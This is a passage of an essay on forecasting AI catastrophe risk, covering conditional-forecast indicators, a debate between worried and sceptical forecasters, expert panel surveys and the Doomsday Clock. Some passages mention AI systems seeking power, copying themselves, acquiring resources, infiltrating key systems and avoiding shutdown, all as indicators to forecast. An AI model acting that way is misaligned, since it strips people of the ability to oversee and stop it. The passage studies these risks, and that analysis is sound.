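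As the last row shows, neither group would change its estimate of extinction risk much if corruption or autocracy rose dramatically. Such a rise could still be strong evidence of lock-in or disempowerment, which the study did not ask about.

Several indicators together can be more informative than one. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four events: administrative disempowerment, feasible pathogens, mass deaths with a poor response, and a shutdown over power-seeking. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

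All these figures are expected updates, meaning people's own predictions of how they would change their minds, and nobody has yet observed whether they would. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates, years before any of the interview questions was due to be settled. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that other events, or thinking through scenarios, may have caused this. They propose asking the participants again once the 2030 questions have answers.

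In August 2024, the institute opened its ultimate question and the four leading indicators to the public through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), but few people took part. By January 2025, 16 forecasters had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* and put the chance at 7.9%, compared with 16% for the study's superforecasters and 37% for its experts. On Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 22 forecasters gave a 69% chance that the policy response would be insufficient.

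Another 12 gave a 70% chance on Metaculus' question *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, which asks about shutdowns over power-seeking. The warning shots of 2026 may not settle that question, because the study's version requires developers to try to disable or destroy a system, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it does something like infiltrating key systems or acquiring significant resources. Whoever judges the question would have to decide whether a temporary pause in training is enough.

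### An attempt to settle the disagreement

The institute had already tried to find evidence that would bring two opposed groups together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of debate in the spring of 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

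During the debate, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small convergence was due to the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

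Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair from opposite sides, learning the answer should shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. This is an average over both possible answers, so one answer could shrink the gap more.

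The low figure follows partly from the consistency rule above. People who expect a future event to raise their estimate on average should raise it now. If both sides agreed that some test would probably bring their estimates closer together, those estimates would already be closer.

The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. They also cared about new lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. The worried group learned most from questions about alignment and alignment research. They would also be reassured if AI had not shown the abilities in the METR question by 2030. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds, although an outsider learns little from such a change without knowing the reason for it.

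Economic effects and progress on many AI abilities are often discussed, but they were weak indicators. A likely reason is that both groups already expected AI to become extremely capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work. An economic boom would therefore match both groups' expectations without showing whether AI systems had dangerous goals or whether people could still stop them. The score for deep-learning revenue suggests that some economic measures are slightly better indicators, at least for superforecasters.

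The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected it by 2450. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed, and if the sceptics are right, society has centuries to notice and correct its mistakes.

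The definition of catastrophe may also hide some agreement. It required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a population below one million or a tiny world economy. A future in which AI ruled over billions of comfortable people would not count, even if those people had permanently lost all influence. Indicators that score poorly against this definition may therefore be more useful for detecting disempowerment.

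One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, suggested that the worried group relies on theory because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, which takes a longer argument than predicting that things will go on as before. Another reader agreed that this was probably the reason, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against its argument.

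### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a larger and more recent source, regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Together, these medians imply a roughly 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

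The panel also considered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
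| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The speed of progress may therefore be a useful indicator. Suppose an observer uses these medians for 2100 and thinks the two scenarios are equally likely. Learning which one came true would provide about 7% of the maximum value of information, similar to the superforecasters' top score in the conditional trees study. The observer would know the answer by 2030 without a disaster, whereas the indicator of a million deaths requires one. But the comparison is rough, because the two studies surveyed different people about different catastrophes, and real progress may fall between the two scenarios.

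Rapid progress could also bring large benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the next survey, whose forecasts for a rapid scenario included a ten-year increase in life expectancy. Evidence that progress is rapid would therefore raise both the estimated risk of catastrophe and the hope of longer lives.

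Whether an event counts towards a forecast can depend on how the question is worded. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued its order against Anthropic's models. The order did not count under the institute's rules because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who checked only whether the question had resolved would therefore miss the most forceful government action of the year.

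Other surveys produce figures that are hard to reconcile. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts. They gave each of 24 AI risks a more than 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even with practical safeguards, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be above 70%. But the risks probably overlap a great deal, and people may overestimate small probabilities when they consider dangers one at a time.

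### The forecasters' record

Nobody can check forecasts about 2100, but some shorter-term ones now have answers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 people, whom Hadshar counts as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups did badly on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did better than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

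In a similar case in late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

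However, one reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. The best score by a single model therefore rose from one to five, but the number of problems solved by at least one model rose only from three to five.

Forecasters may be adjusting their expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Both groups expected AI to complete tasks of about three and a half hours at that success rate by the end of 2026, up from a baseline of 1.5 hours, so their accuracy will soon be easier to judge.

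If experts have underestimated the speed of AI progress, their own estimates suggest that they have also underestimated its dangers. Using the medians in the table, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80% should put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3.6%. If evidence of faster progress raises that 20% to 50%, the estimate should rise to 6%. But this assumes that the experts are right about how dangerous each scenario would be, and their record of forecasting results on programming tests is little evidence of that.

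Published forecasts can also contain mistakes. In an early LEAP survey, panelists predicted what share of the panel would later choose each description of AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported their answers as probabilities. A panelist who expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" may think the chance of rapid progress is much higher or lower than 25%. The institute corrected the report after outside criticism, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

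### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known expert judgement of humanity's danger is the Doomsday Clock, which expresses danger as time left before midnight rather than as a probability. In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others founded the Bulletin in 1945, and it introduced the clock two years later. Its Science and Security Board sets the time each year after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

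The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) bases the Doomsday Clock's setting on four dangers: nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI. The Bulletin's board also cites the rise of autocracy, which it considers a threat to cooperation rather than an existential danger in itself. It gives no weights for these factors and no formula for combining them. If nuclear danger fell while the danger from AI rose by as much, the clock could stay where it was and show neither change.

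The number of seconds on the Doomsday Clock has no fixed meaning. In 1991, at the end of the Cold War, the clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight, 12 times as far away as the current 85 seconds, but the board that sets it does not claim that the world is now 12 times as dangerous. No one can calculate a likelihood ratio for the clock, because there has been no doomsday to compare its readings with. The board's written reasons are more useful because readers can check them one by one. For example, when it set the clock to 85 seconds, the board warned that the last major treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons was about to expire.

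In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker called the Doomsday Clock a propaganda stunt that does not track objective indicators. He noted that it was further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the much calmer year of 2007. The board that sets the clock was also counting climate change by 2007, which weakens his comparison but is also a reason not to read the clock's history as a single series.

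The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2026 statement calls the Doomsday Clock an indicator of the world's vulnerability to catastrophe from man-made technologies. The clock is also meant to prompt action. Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's founding editor, said the aim was to scare people into rationality, and the 2026 statement urges governments to act and citizens to insist that they do. The clock serves this second purpose well, since newspapers around the world report each new setting. It is less suited to measurement, because a board that wants to prompt action has a reason to move the hands when the public grows complacent, even if the danger has not changed. The clock can also miss short crises. It did not move during the Cuban missile crisis, and a board that sets the time once a year could easily miss an AI crisis of the same length.
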